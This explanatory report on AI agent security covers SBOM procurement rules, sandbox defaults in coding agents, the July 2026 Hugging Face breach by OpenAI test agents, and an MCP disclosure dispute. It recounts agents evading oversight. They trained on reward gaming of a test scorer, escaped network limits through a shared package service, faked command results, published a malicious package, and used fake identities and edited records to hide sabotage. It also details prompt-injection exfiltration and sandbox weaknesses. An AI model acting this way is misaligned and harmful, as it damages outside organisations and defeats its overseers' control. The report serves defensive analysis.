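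Kainan and Hershman describe the system's parts but report no trial of it, so its cost and reliability are unknown. They also state its main weakness, which is that a valid signature does not show that the logs are complete or true. A session that bypassed the logging software would leave no trace. The logs would contain whatever the agents had read, possibly including passwords and customers' details, so the shop would have to protect the logs as carefully as the systems they describe. The gate can also use a language model to judge whether a session stayed on its task, but the model could be wrong, and instructions an attacker planted in the log might influence its output.

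### What federal suppliers had to do

The United States first promoted software bills of materials (SBOMs) through government purchasing. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software that many federal agencies used. In Executive Order 14028, signed on 12 May 2021, President Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue guidance on giving purchasers an SBOM for each product. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) traces the first official list of minimum elements for an SBOM, from July 2021, to the same order.

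The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022 and amended it with M-23-16 in June 2023. Agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using certain third-party software, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA wrote a standard form for the attestation, and the process applied across the government from 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as a response to SolarWinds and similar attacks.

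A senior representative of the company stated on the form that the company followed practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The company had to protect the environments where it built its software, keep provenance records for its own code and for third-party components as far as feasible, check for vulnerabilities and run a disclosure programme. The form addressed two of the three safeguards, provenance and disclosure, but relied mainly on the company's word. It did not include an SBOM, though an agency could ask for one.

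In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14144 called for suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, and for CISA to check them. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed those provisions but kept NIST's work on updating the framework.

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026 by rescinding both memoranda. Vought, the director of OMB, called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and must now write security policies to suit their own risks. They may continue to use the attestation form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. The claim by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues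 that any company working with the federal government must produce SBOMs was therefore already out of date when it was published four months later.

Law firms disagree about how the change affects suppliers. Wiley notes that the old attestation created some uncertainty, while Morrison Foerster expects the new ad hoc approach to create more. A company that sells to five agencies could now receive five different sets of questions. Some programmes may require more than the old rules did. Greenberg Traurig reported in October 2025 that contractors for Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, would need detailed bills of materials from their whole supply chain.

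### Did the attestations improve security?

Vought gives no data for his view that the rules were unproven or burdensome, and a lack of proof doesn't mean they failed. Their effect would be hard to measure because the standard process was in force across the government for less than two years and applied to all covered suppliers, leaving no obvious comparison group. Signed forms record what companies claim to do, so counting them would not show how many attacks the practices had prevented.

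The TanStack attack suggests a limit to what such a form could achieve, because a supplier could have followed every practice on it and still installed a malicious TanStack package with valid provenance. The form also did not directly bind the developer of a free skill or MCP server, who sells nothing to the government. At most, it could have encouraged the company selling the finished agent to examine the components more closely.

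According to CISA, an organisation that has software bills of materials (SBOMs) can respond much faster to a new vulnerability because it can search them for the affected component. This is plausible, but CISA offers no measurements, and the benefit disappears if the SBOM omits the component. CISA recommends checking SBOMs against source repositories or with tools that analyse the finished software, which may be a better use of a supplier's time than signing another attestation.

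### What the current guidance asks of AI suppliers

CISA's 2026 minimum elements apply to AI software but add no fields for it. CISA suggests model cards and data cards may contain useful information, and refers readers to the G7 list for the rest. Both the minimum elements and the G7 list are voluntary. OMB's January memorandum refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft, which CISA also described as "voluntary guidance". Suppliers who sell in Europe may prepare an SBOM anyway, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one.

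A federal agency that wanted to buy a system like the web shop's would therefore have to write its own requirements. It could ask for the 17 standard fields and the G7 elements for models, then add the prompts, the full text of the skills, the permissions and the links between agents. For cloud platforms, OMB tells agencies that choose an SBOM clause to specify that it covers the software running in production. The same clause could cover the bug tracker's remote server if the agency bought the service directly. If the tracker were part of another company's product, that product's supplier would have to get the list from the tracker company.

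Frequent changes would make such a contract hard to carry out. CISA warns that issuing a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm the supplier and the customer, and suggests that customers could instead fetch the current list automatically. An agent system may change even more often, because an edited prompt or a new tool description can alter its behaviour without a software release. The contract would have to specify which changes require a new bill of materials. These should probably include new permissions and new links between agents.

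## Sandbox defaults in AI coding agents

A bill of materials can record that the shop's file server may read only the source folder, but enforcing that limit takes a sandbox, a barrier that restricts what a running program can reach. Under isolation by default, the sandbox is already on when the user first starts the agent and covers any component the user adds later. None of the coding agents compared below fully meets this standard.

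### Five kinds of access

Desktop operating systems normally let a program do almost anything the user who started it could do. A sandbox for an agent's components has to restrict at least their access to files, outgoing connections, credentials, other programs and persistent settings.

Limits on writing files prevent damage but don't stop theft, which only requires reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets a command write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user has added. By default, the command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.

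To steal a secret, a component also has to send it somewhere. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct network connection. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that compares each site's name with a list of approved sites. Because the proxy checks only the name, a command allowed to reach github.com could upload stolen data to an attacker's account there. The proxy also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a command may be able to give it an approved site's name but reach a different site.

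A sandbox can let a component use a credential without exposing it. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy inserts the token only in requests to approved sites. A malicious command could still misuse the token while running, but could not copy it for later use. The user has to list each credential to protect because Claude Code has no built-in list. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a simpler method for the cloud version of Codex, which makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

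The sandbox's limits must also apply to any program the component starts. Operating systems can do this automatically, but they do not restrict a program that is already running outside the sandbox and accepts the component's requests. For example, Docker, a widely used system for running software in containers, takes commands through a local connection point called a socket. A component that can use this socket effectively controls the whole machine.

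A component that can edit the agent's settings or the shell's startup file can also arrange for its code to run outside the sandbox next time, much as the TanStack malware did with Claude Code's settings. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to such files even inside the working folder, and Codex makes its own settings folder and Git's records read-only. Neither protects every file that somebody may later run. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that a command with write access can change a project's build scripts, which another person may then run without a sandbox.

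Network and file limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program using features built into macOS or Linux. A container gives the program its own files and network settings but normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. The setup ratings in the table come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026) and apply to Claude Code.

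| Mechanism | What it confines | Main gap | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox around each command | Shell commands and the programs they start | MCP servers, hooks and the agent's own file tools | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| Operating-system sandbox around the whole agent | Those tools and servers as well | Flaws in the shared kernel | Low |
| Container | The whole development environment | Flaws in the shared kernel | Medium to high |
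| Virtual machine | A full operating system | Files and credentials the user shares with it | High, or none if Anthropic hosts it |

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* called the loss of speed "minimal" and said some file operations were slightly slower, but gave no figures. Compatibility seems to be the larger problem. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it, even to an approved host. On macOS, Git can't connect either when it uses SSH, a common login method. The usual fix is to run the tool outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

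No isolation mechanism protects what the user deliberately puts inside it. Anthropic notes that any sandbox with a network connection can leak what the agent can read, and any sandbox that lets the agent change the project can damage the code. If the shop gave its coding agent a virtual machine with the source code, a GitHub token and an open internet connection, an attacker could steal the code more easily than from an ordinary operating-system sandbox with no network. The virtual machine would mainly protect the rest of the employee's computer.

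### What four agents confine on first run

The next table compares the sandbox defaults of Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Docker Agent, using their makers' documentation from June to October 2026. The entries for OpenClaw and Docker Agent are based on OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* and Docker's *Sandbox Mode*. Defaults can change with any release, so the entries apply only to the dates shown.

| Agent | Documentation | Confined on first run | User must switch on | Plugins and MCP servers |
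|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 October 2026, covering versions up to 2.1.285 | Nothing; permission rules and prompts apply | The sandbox | Local MCP servers, hooks and plugin monitors run outside it |
| Codex | 7 June and 2 July 2026, naming version 0.138.0 | Commands can write only to the workspace and have no network | Network access, if needed | MCP servers and app connectors are outside the command sandbox |
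| OpenClaw | 9 July 2026 | Nothing | The sandbox | The main program stays on the host; some servers and plugins stop working in sandboxed sessions |
| Docker Agent | August 2026 | Nothing without the `--sandbox` option | The `--sandbox` option | Agent processes run in the virtual machine, probably including local servers they start |

Codex is the only one of the four with a sandbox on by default. It may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, and it recommends that mode for folders without version control. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits. Unless the user changes a setting, Claude Code instead runs the command without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start. It also runs commands without a sandbox on Windows outside the Linux subsystem.

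OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.6.9 also describes the sandbox as optional. When enabled, the sandbox is fairly strict. Its default container has no network access, a read-only system and a separate workspace without the user's files. In this container, the fake weather skill on ClawHub would probably have had no access to the agent's configuration file or the network. But many useful skills would also fail, because the container lacks Node, which runs most JavaScript tools, and cannot download packages.

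Docker's virtual machines are also restrictive by default. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a local sandbox blocks outgoing web and SSH connections unless a rule allows the destination. The agent can still change files in the working folder, which Docker shares with the virtual machine.

The last column of the table matters most for third-party components. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers a skill's script, because the agent runs the script as a shell command. It doesn't cover the shop's local file server, which starts as a separate process with the employee's full access. For the same reason, it would not have confined the malware in the dforge-mcp server. OpenAI says MCP servers in Codex "use their own controls", but a local server may have none. Codex asks for approval before calling any tool that its server has labelled destructive, but a malicious server could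 omit the label.

Claude Code users can close this gap by running the whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which was still a beta research preview in November 2026. They have to let the agent write to its own settings folder but block writes to the files there that could start new servers or hooks the next time it runs. When a sandboxed session uses Codex, OpenClaw instead turns off the user's MCP servers and app-based plugins by default, because they would run on the host.

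A company can use Claude Code's central settings to require the per-command sandbox for every developer. Claude Code cannot require a container or the sandbox runtime, so a company that wants to confine MCP servers needs other software to stop the agent from running outside the approved environment.

### Why approval prompts and command filters are not isolation

A permission rule in Claude Code determines whether an action may start. According to the University of Vermont's user guidance, Claude Code checks these rules before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox during the run. A rule can therefore approve a command that does more than the command's name suggests. For example, a command to run a project's tests runs whatever code the project's files contain, which may include code the agent wrote a minute earlier.

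*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and other organisations, describes an attack that exploited a flaw in Claude Code's earlier list of approved commands. Following instructions hidden in a code file, the agent read secret keys from a settings file. It then ran `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable, with the keys as part of the computer's name. To look up that name, the machine sent it to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had overlooked `ping`. The current sandbox would have blocked the attack at the network, without anyone having to recognise `ping` as a risk.

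People who see many approval prompts tend to read them less carefully, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. If the user has already approved every command beginning with `curl`, a download tool, the agent can rerun a failed `curl` command outside the sandbox without a new prompt. Strict mode disables reruns outside the sandbox.

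In some agents, a second model reviews each action instead of a person. Anthropic calls its reviewer a classifier and says it is "not an isolation boundary". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that researchers have bypassed a model and its guard together by designing one attack for each. A model's own judgement is no more reliable. In the 2026 ClawHub tests, the agent put attack payloads into its own shell commands.

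Reviewers are more useful when they judge only requests to go beyond a sandbox's limits. Codex can send a reviewer only the requests that already need approval, such as a blocked connection, and it stops the action if the review fails or times out. The reviewer can still be wrong, but the sandbox still limits everything else the agent does.

### Treating the model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, revised November 2026) argues that developers should assume the model may request any action. A reference monitor, a small trusted program outside the model, would check every request against a written policy. The monitor checks only the action and not the reason for it, so this approach covers requests that result from an attacker's instructions, an honest error or a model's harmful aims.

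The researchers examine eleven real attacks on agents and identify the security principles each one violated. In their table, all eleven involved an improper flow of information and six involved excessive privilege, though their text describes a seventh case of excessive privilege. They chose the cases themselves and did not rebuild the systems to test which defences would have worked, so the counts are better evidence of what went wrong than of how to prevent it. They propose three mechanisms and discuss the obstacles to each.

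Separating instructions from data would prevent an agent from obeying text in a bug report. Processors do something similar by marking an area of memory as either writable or executable, but not both. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, and the researchers expect persistent attackers to keep defeating models trained to distinguish instructions from data. Perfect separation would also prevent an agent from following the instructions it needs in the manual for an unfamiliar service. An attacker could still do harm with data alone, for example by supplying a false account number that the agent puts into a payment.

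**Least privilege** means giving a component only the access its task requires. To apply it, someone has to turn a request, such as an employee's request to fix a checkout page, into a formal policy. The policy is correct if it allows the same actions as the request in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can fully check this, because the request is ambiguous. It doesn't define "sensitive" data, and the task may change as the agent learns more. A language model could write the policy, but then the guarantee would depend on how that model interprets the request.

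**Information flow control** limits what happens to data after a component has gained access to it. The system attaches labels such as "private" or "untrusted" to each piece of data and tracks them. With ordinary programs, it can often tell which inputs affected an output. With a language model, it currently has to assume that all of them did. If *L(x)* is the set of labels on *x* and the model has read *x₁* to *xₙ*, the rule is:

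*L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)*

Suppose the shop's planning agent reads a public bug report and a private customer record. Everything it writes afterwards is labelled both untrusted and private, even a comment that says only "fixed". A rule against sending private data to the bug tracker would block that comment. Once the agent has read enough, every output has every label, so the labels no longer help anyone decide which outputs to block.

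Systems can make exceptions, such as releasing one private item for a stated purpose, but someone has to authorise them safely. The researchers suggest that provenance could help. A known maintainer's signature on a piece of documentation might justify fewer restrictions, though not automatic trust.

The researchers also answer the objection that capable models will break out of any sandbox. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents got past network limits through a shared service that could make outside connections for them. The researchers treat this as a faulty barrier, not as proof that barriers fail in general. They add that developers can inspect a written policy and tighten it without allowing actions it already forbids. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of attack doesn't ensure that it will still refuse others.

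### What browsers and phones had that agents lack

Android keeps each application's files separate from other applications' files. Android's developers define a list of permissions, the application's developer chooses which to request, and the user can agree or refuse. Web browsers likewise confine the code a page loads. A site's owner can specify which sources may supply scripts and can put outside content in a restricted frame.

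These rules applied to every application because the platform starts each one and controls its access to the machine. An Android developer cannot opt out of the sandbox. A coding agent, however, is usually an ordinary desktop program on an operating system that gives such programs broad access, so its maker decides whether to add limits and which components they cover.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies several other differences. A phone application does a fairly fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task may be new each time. A browser can identify the address a script came from, but an agent often cannot identify where a sentence in its context originated. A site's owner chooses the page's outside code, while an agent may find its next instructions on its own. Finally, phones and browsers have layers that interpret different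 kinds of requests. An operating system can block access to a file, and a browser can control which site receives a login cookie. An agent turns a general request directly into low-level commands, with no layer in between where a rule such as "share nothing private" has an exact meaning.

These differences apply less to an agent's components than to the agent as a whole. An MCP server that reads files does much the same thing every day, like a phone application. The agent starts local servers, so its maker could sandbox each one, as a phone does with applications. Anthropic's runtime can already sandbox a single server. The main things missing are a standard list in which each server declares the folders, sites and credentials it needs, and an agent that blocks access to everything else.

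An agent maker would find it harder to impose such a rule than the owner of a phone system did. Existing servers would stop working until somebody wrote their permission lists, and users could switch to a competing agent that still ran servers without them. A shared standard such as Agent Plugins 1.0 would reduce that risk if all its backers adopted the rule. Even with permission lists, people can approve a request without understanding it, as happens on phones.

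### Agents that need broad access

The usual objection to strict sandbox limits is that agents are useful because they can do unexpected things. To repair a checkout page, for example, a coding agent may need the source code, a test database, a package registry and the manual for a payment service that nobody mentioned at the start. Having an employee approve each item reduces the time the agent saves, but if the employee approves everything in advance, the sandbox protects very little.

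Since version 2.1.271, Claude Code's automatic mode can request access to a list of sites for a single command. A classifier reviews the sites together with the command, and the access ends when the command does, which makes it much narrower than opening a site for the whole session. But because one model writes the request and another approves it, a convincing false instruction in a bug report might mislead both models. A company's list of forbidden sites still applies, and a locked list of permitted sites prevents these extra requests altogether.

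Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. They would not have been enough at TanStack, where the malware used a token within minutes of taking it. Limiting what a token can do therefore matters more. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential for the repository.

Giving the agent its own account applies the same idea to a whole service. The shop could give its coding agent an account that can propose changes but not merge them. It could also divide access between the two agents, so that the planning agent reads public bug reports but has no access to the code, and the coding agent changes the code but has no internet connection. Attackers could still try to pass instructions from one agent to the other through the task messages. Separate accounts suit a personal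 agent such as OpenClaw less well, because people install it to act in their own email and calendar.

There is little evidence about how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that reduced approval requests while preserving the agent's ability to finish tasks, but gives no figures. OpenAI says its security staff use Codex logs, which include approval decisions and blocked connections, to investigate alerts. A company could use similar logs to count how often a limit stopped legitimate work. It could also run the same tasks with and without the limit and compare how many the agent completed.

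A sandboxed agent may finish fewer tasks than one with unlimited access, but many users are choosing between a sandbox and constant requests for approval. Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking, because the operating system limits the damage they can do. A sandbox may therefore make the agent more useful for work that stays inside the project folder. It is likely to interfere most with work that depends on databases, containers and outside services, where users have the strongest reason to switch it off.

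## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: isolation between agents

Agents in separate sandboxes may still reach each other through something they share. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages through a service they all used to install packages, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a public host of AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the case in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

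METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the exchange. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The separation that OpenAI assumed

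The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI gave each agent its own container and no direct internet connection. The agents installed packages from an internal copy of the public registries, which OpenAI ran with a product called Artifactory. Until early July, many of the agents used the same login. The web shop's two agents would likewise share a service if they installed packages from an internal copy of npm.

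According to METR, the package service Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. It therefore connected the agents even though containers kept their files and programs apart. Some agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The two explanations overlap. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found signs that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. METR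 understands that OpenAI never used the check the agents were trying to deceive.

### Ten weeks from the first message to the discovery

The first known message dates from 12 May. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 69 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent asks other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access | None reported |
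| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the improvised message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service | Takes the service offline, rebuilds it and removes the shared login from new work |
| 8 July | Agents establish a new message channel, a day after testing resumes | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
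| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads to an investigation | Stops the test and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

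Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that on-call staff had found the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about it or understand its significance. An alert about agents communicating without permission therefore needs to reach someone who can stop the work.

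OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network limits. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, the system calls staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but this is a check against a case it already knew about. Some of the other measures were still in development in August.

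### What isolation between agents has to cover

Let *W(a)* be the set of places where agent *a* can write, and *R(b)* the set of places that agent *b* can read. Agent *a* can leave a message for *b* if the two sets overlap:

*W(a) ∩ R(b) ≠ ∅*

To isolate the agents, a company has to keep these sets apart for every pair, in both directions, and make sure that no service copies data from one agent's area to another's. A group of *n* agents has *n(n − 1)* such directions, which is two for the web shop and 1,438,800 for 1,200 agents. That is too many to check one by one. Since a single place that every agent can read and write connects them all, it makes more sense to examine each shared service.

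Switching off the official message channel does not isolate agents that share a package service. OpenAI gives some agents a tool for working together, but this group used an unofficial channel. A bill of materials based on the intended design would have shown no messages between them, so the search for affected agents described for the web shop would have missed the other agents in the group. To avoid this, a package service should accept only requests for approved packages and should not reveal one agent's requests to another. A separate store for each agent would be safer but would need more space and maintenance.

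Shared credentials make it harder to tell which agent did what, or to cut off one agent without cutting off the others. Separate logins solve that problem but don't necessarily prevent agents from communicating. METR found that the July channel needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared login had not been enough.

Agents can also communicate through storage without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents based on another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. A company should therefore erase shared storage between unrelated jobs and replace any credentials that agents may have saved there.

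OpenAI had rebuilt the package service on 6 July, which METR says wiped the old messages. But the research model had been trained while the earlier message board existed, and erasing the messages did not change what it had learned. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised collaboration in rare cases, and thinks this probably made the model more likely to try it again.

The shop could test the separation between its agents by having one agent write a random string everywhere it can, then searching for that string from the other agent's environment. The string should appear only in the task messages and other places the shop has chosen to share. This test would catch obvious connections but not an undiscovered flaw, so the shop would still need separate limits on the network and on each agent's account.

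### What a record of each message's origin can do

METR's investigators had to work out which agent wrote each message by matching the messages to the agents' transcripts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions, which the investigators reconstructed. From a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that their collection included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

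A provenance record would make this a simple search. A company could extend Kainan and Hershman's signed records from code changes to every message and file, adding the sender, the time and the sender's sources. If an agent shared a stolen password or a malicious script, the company could find out who received it. The record could also prevent impersonation, which happened by accident on 13 July when one agent posted under another's name.

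The agents responded by signing some of their messages. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. No trusted authority had linked the keys to particular agents, so a signature showed only that the same key had signed several messages. METR also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

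METR believes one of the coordinators developed the scheme largely to prove who was giving orders such as "go" and "hold". Reliable signatures could therefore have made the unauthorised group better organised. A company also needs rules about which agents may give orders to which others. The shop's coding agent should accept a task only if the signature is valid and the sender is the planning agent, though an attacker's words in a bug report could still reach it through the planning agent.

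The record would also miss unofficial channels, and agents may try to falsify it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the result of a command. The cases it found were small experiments, but METR can't rule out others that were harder to detect. The recording software therefore has to run where the agents cannot alter it.

METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. METR did not check OpenAI's separate report. Because the transcripts were long, METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and some of those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The message counts are more reliable than the explanations of why agents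 acted as they did.

### Agents that attack the component supply chain

During the same tests, agents got OpenAI's package service to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that the substitute was used in anyone's work. A program that checked the image against a pinned hash would have rejected it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour, until PyPI's own security systems removed it, and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to look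 for malware. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to reach more of the company's systems.

Users with a one-day waiting period for new packages would not have installed the hostile one. A scanner can't wait, because its job is to examine new packages, so it needs a sandbox that contains no useful credentials. Provenance tracking would have helped little, because the package was hostile from its first version.

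In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a different kind of attempted supply-chain attack. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Review by a second person worked here, because a human maintainer refused the code, but the fake identities could have deceived a project that counted approvals from unknown accounts.

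AISI also found that an agent had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, which later agents discovered and used. AISI had run these agents in virtual machines, and none tried to escape. They were still connected because they could all reach GitHub.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

All three organisations were testing whether models could carry out cyberattacks, and all had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers' agents have. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic had told its models they had no access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment left a connection open. Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then decided it was in a simulation.

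The frequencies depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's six runs are about 0.004% of those it reviewed, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic counted only access to real organisations' systems, whereas AISI counted a wider range of actions. AISI's rate also varied by model, from nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 to one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of AISI's cases came from one connected series of actions, so its rates may not hold in another test.

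In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions its customers use, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. METR did not assess the safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave some incidents when a company runs very large numbers of agents.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk was no longer hypothetical, although those disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. These cases show that separate containers or virtual machines are not enough to keep agents from communicating, but not that agents in an ordinary company are likely to organise an attack.

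The first message in May is perhaps the closest to ordinary work. It came from an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, and it had nothing to do with hacking. Missing files and broken links are common in companies too. After such failures, the web shop could check its logs for messages sent outside the approved channel. It could also give its agents a way to report that they can't complete a task.

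## The Model Context Protocol dispute: disclosing a flaw its maintainer calls intended behaviour

A person who finds a flaw in a component needs somewhere to report it and someone there who agrees that it is a flaw. In April 2026, OX Security, which later produced the *Plug and Pray* figures, made public a disagreement with Anthropic over whether one of its findings was a flaw. OX Security had told Anthropic that MCP software runs whatever command its settings contain, and Anthropic had answered that the protocol was meant to work this way.

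### From a private report to a scanner alert

Coordinated disclosure usually goes through these steps:

1. The finder sends the maintainer a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it.
3. The maintainer prepares a fix in private, and may tell a few large users in advance if they agree to keep it secret.
4. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE.
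5. The maintainer releases the fix with a public advisory, which gives the CVE and the affected versions.
6. Scanners pick up the record from vulnerability databases, compare it with the versions their users have installed, and raise an alert.

OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises that, before the first report arrives, maintainers publish a security policy, choose a response team, set up a private place to work on patches and find a contact who can assign CVEs.

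CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVEs, and each CNA covers certain products. A software company can be the CNA for its own products, GitHub covers open-source projects that it hosts, and the American non-profit MITRE handles cases that no other CNA covers. A project on GitHub normally gets a CVE when its maintainer requests one while drafting an advisory. If the maintainer refuses, the finder can appeal within the CVE programme, which can mark a record as disputed if the parties still disagree.

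The programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The definition also covers behaviour that lets somebody violate a security policy, whether written or implied. The vendor usually writes the policy, so its threat model strongly affects what counts as a vulnerability. If that model excludes malicious servers, an attack by one violates no written policy, but it may still violate an implied one, since most people would expect to sign in to a remote service without giving it control of their computer.

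Another rule determines how many CVEs a shared flaw gets. If nobody can use a library or protocol safely, it gets a single CVE. If safe use is possible, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own.

### How a setting becomes a command

MCP's local transport is called stdio, short for standard input and output. The agent software starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it directly. The settings contain the command that starts the server, which for the web shop's file server might be `python file_server.py`. The official MCP software development kits (SDKs), which other developers build into their products, pass this command to the operating system.

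The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the Linux Foundation body that has governed MCP since December 2025, explains that the protocol originally connected a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a local process. In that setting, the person who writes the command normally owns the computer and gains nothing by attacking it. The danger arises when a product on a shared server lets other people write the command.

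OX found this in GPT Researcher, a research agent whose users could add their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any operating-system command that a user entered ran on the machine hosting the agent. If the command didn't start an MCP server, the user saw an error, but only after the command had run. OX first suspected a library from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code that the library used.

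OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products. The attacker's entry point varies by product.

| How an attacker could supply the command | Product | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|
| Through a web interface | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay Framework, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Reported |
| Through a web interface, after registering | Bisheng | Patched |
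| In JSON settings, after logging in | LiteLLM | Patched |
| By adding harmful arguments to a permitted command | Upsonic | Warning |
| By hiding an instruction in text that the agent reads | Windsurf | Reported |
| By changing the connection type in transit | DocsGPT | Patched |

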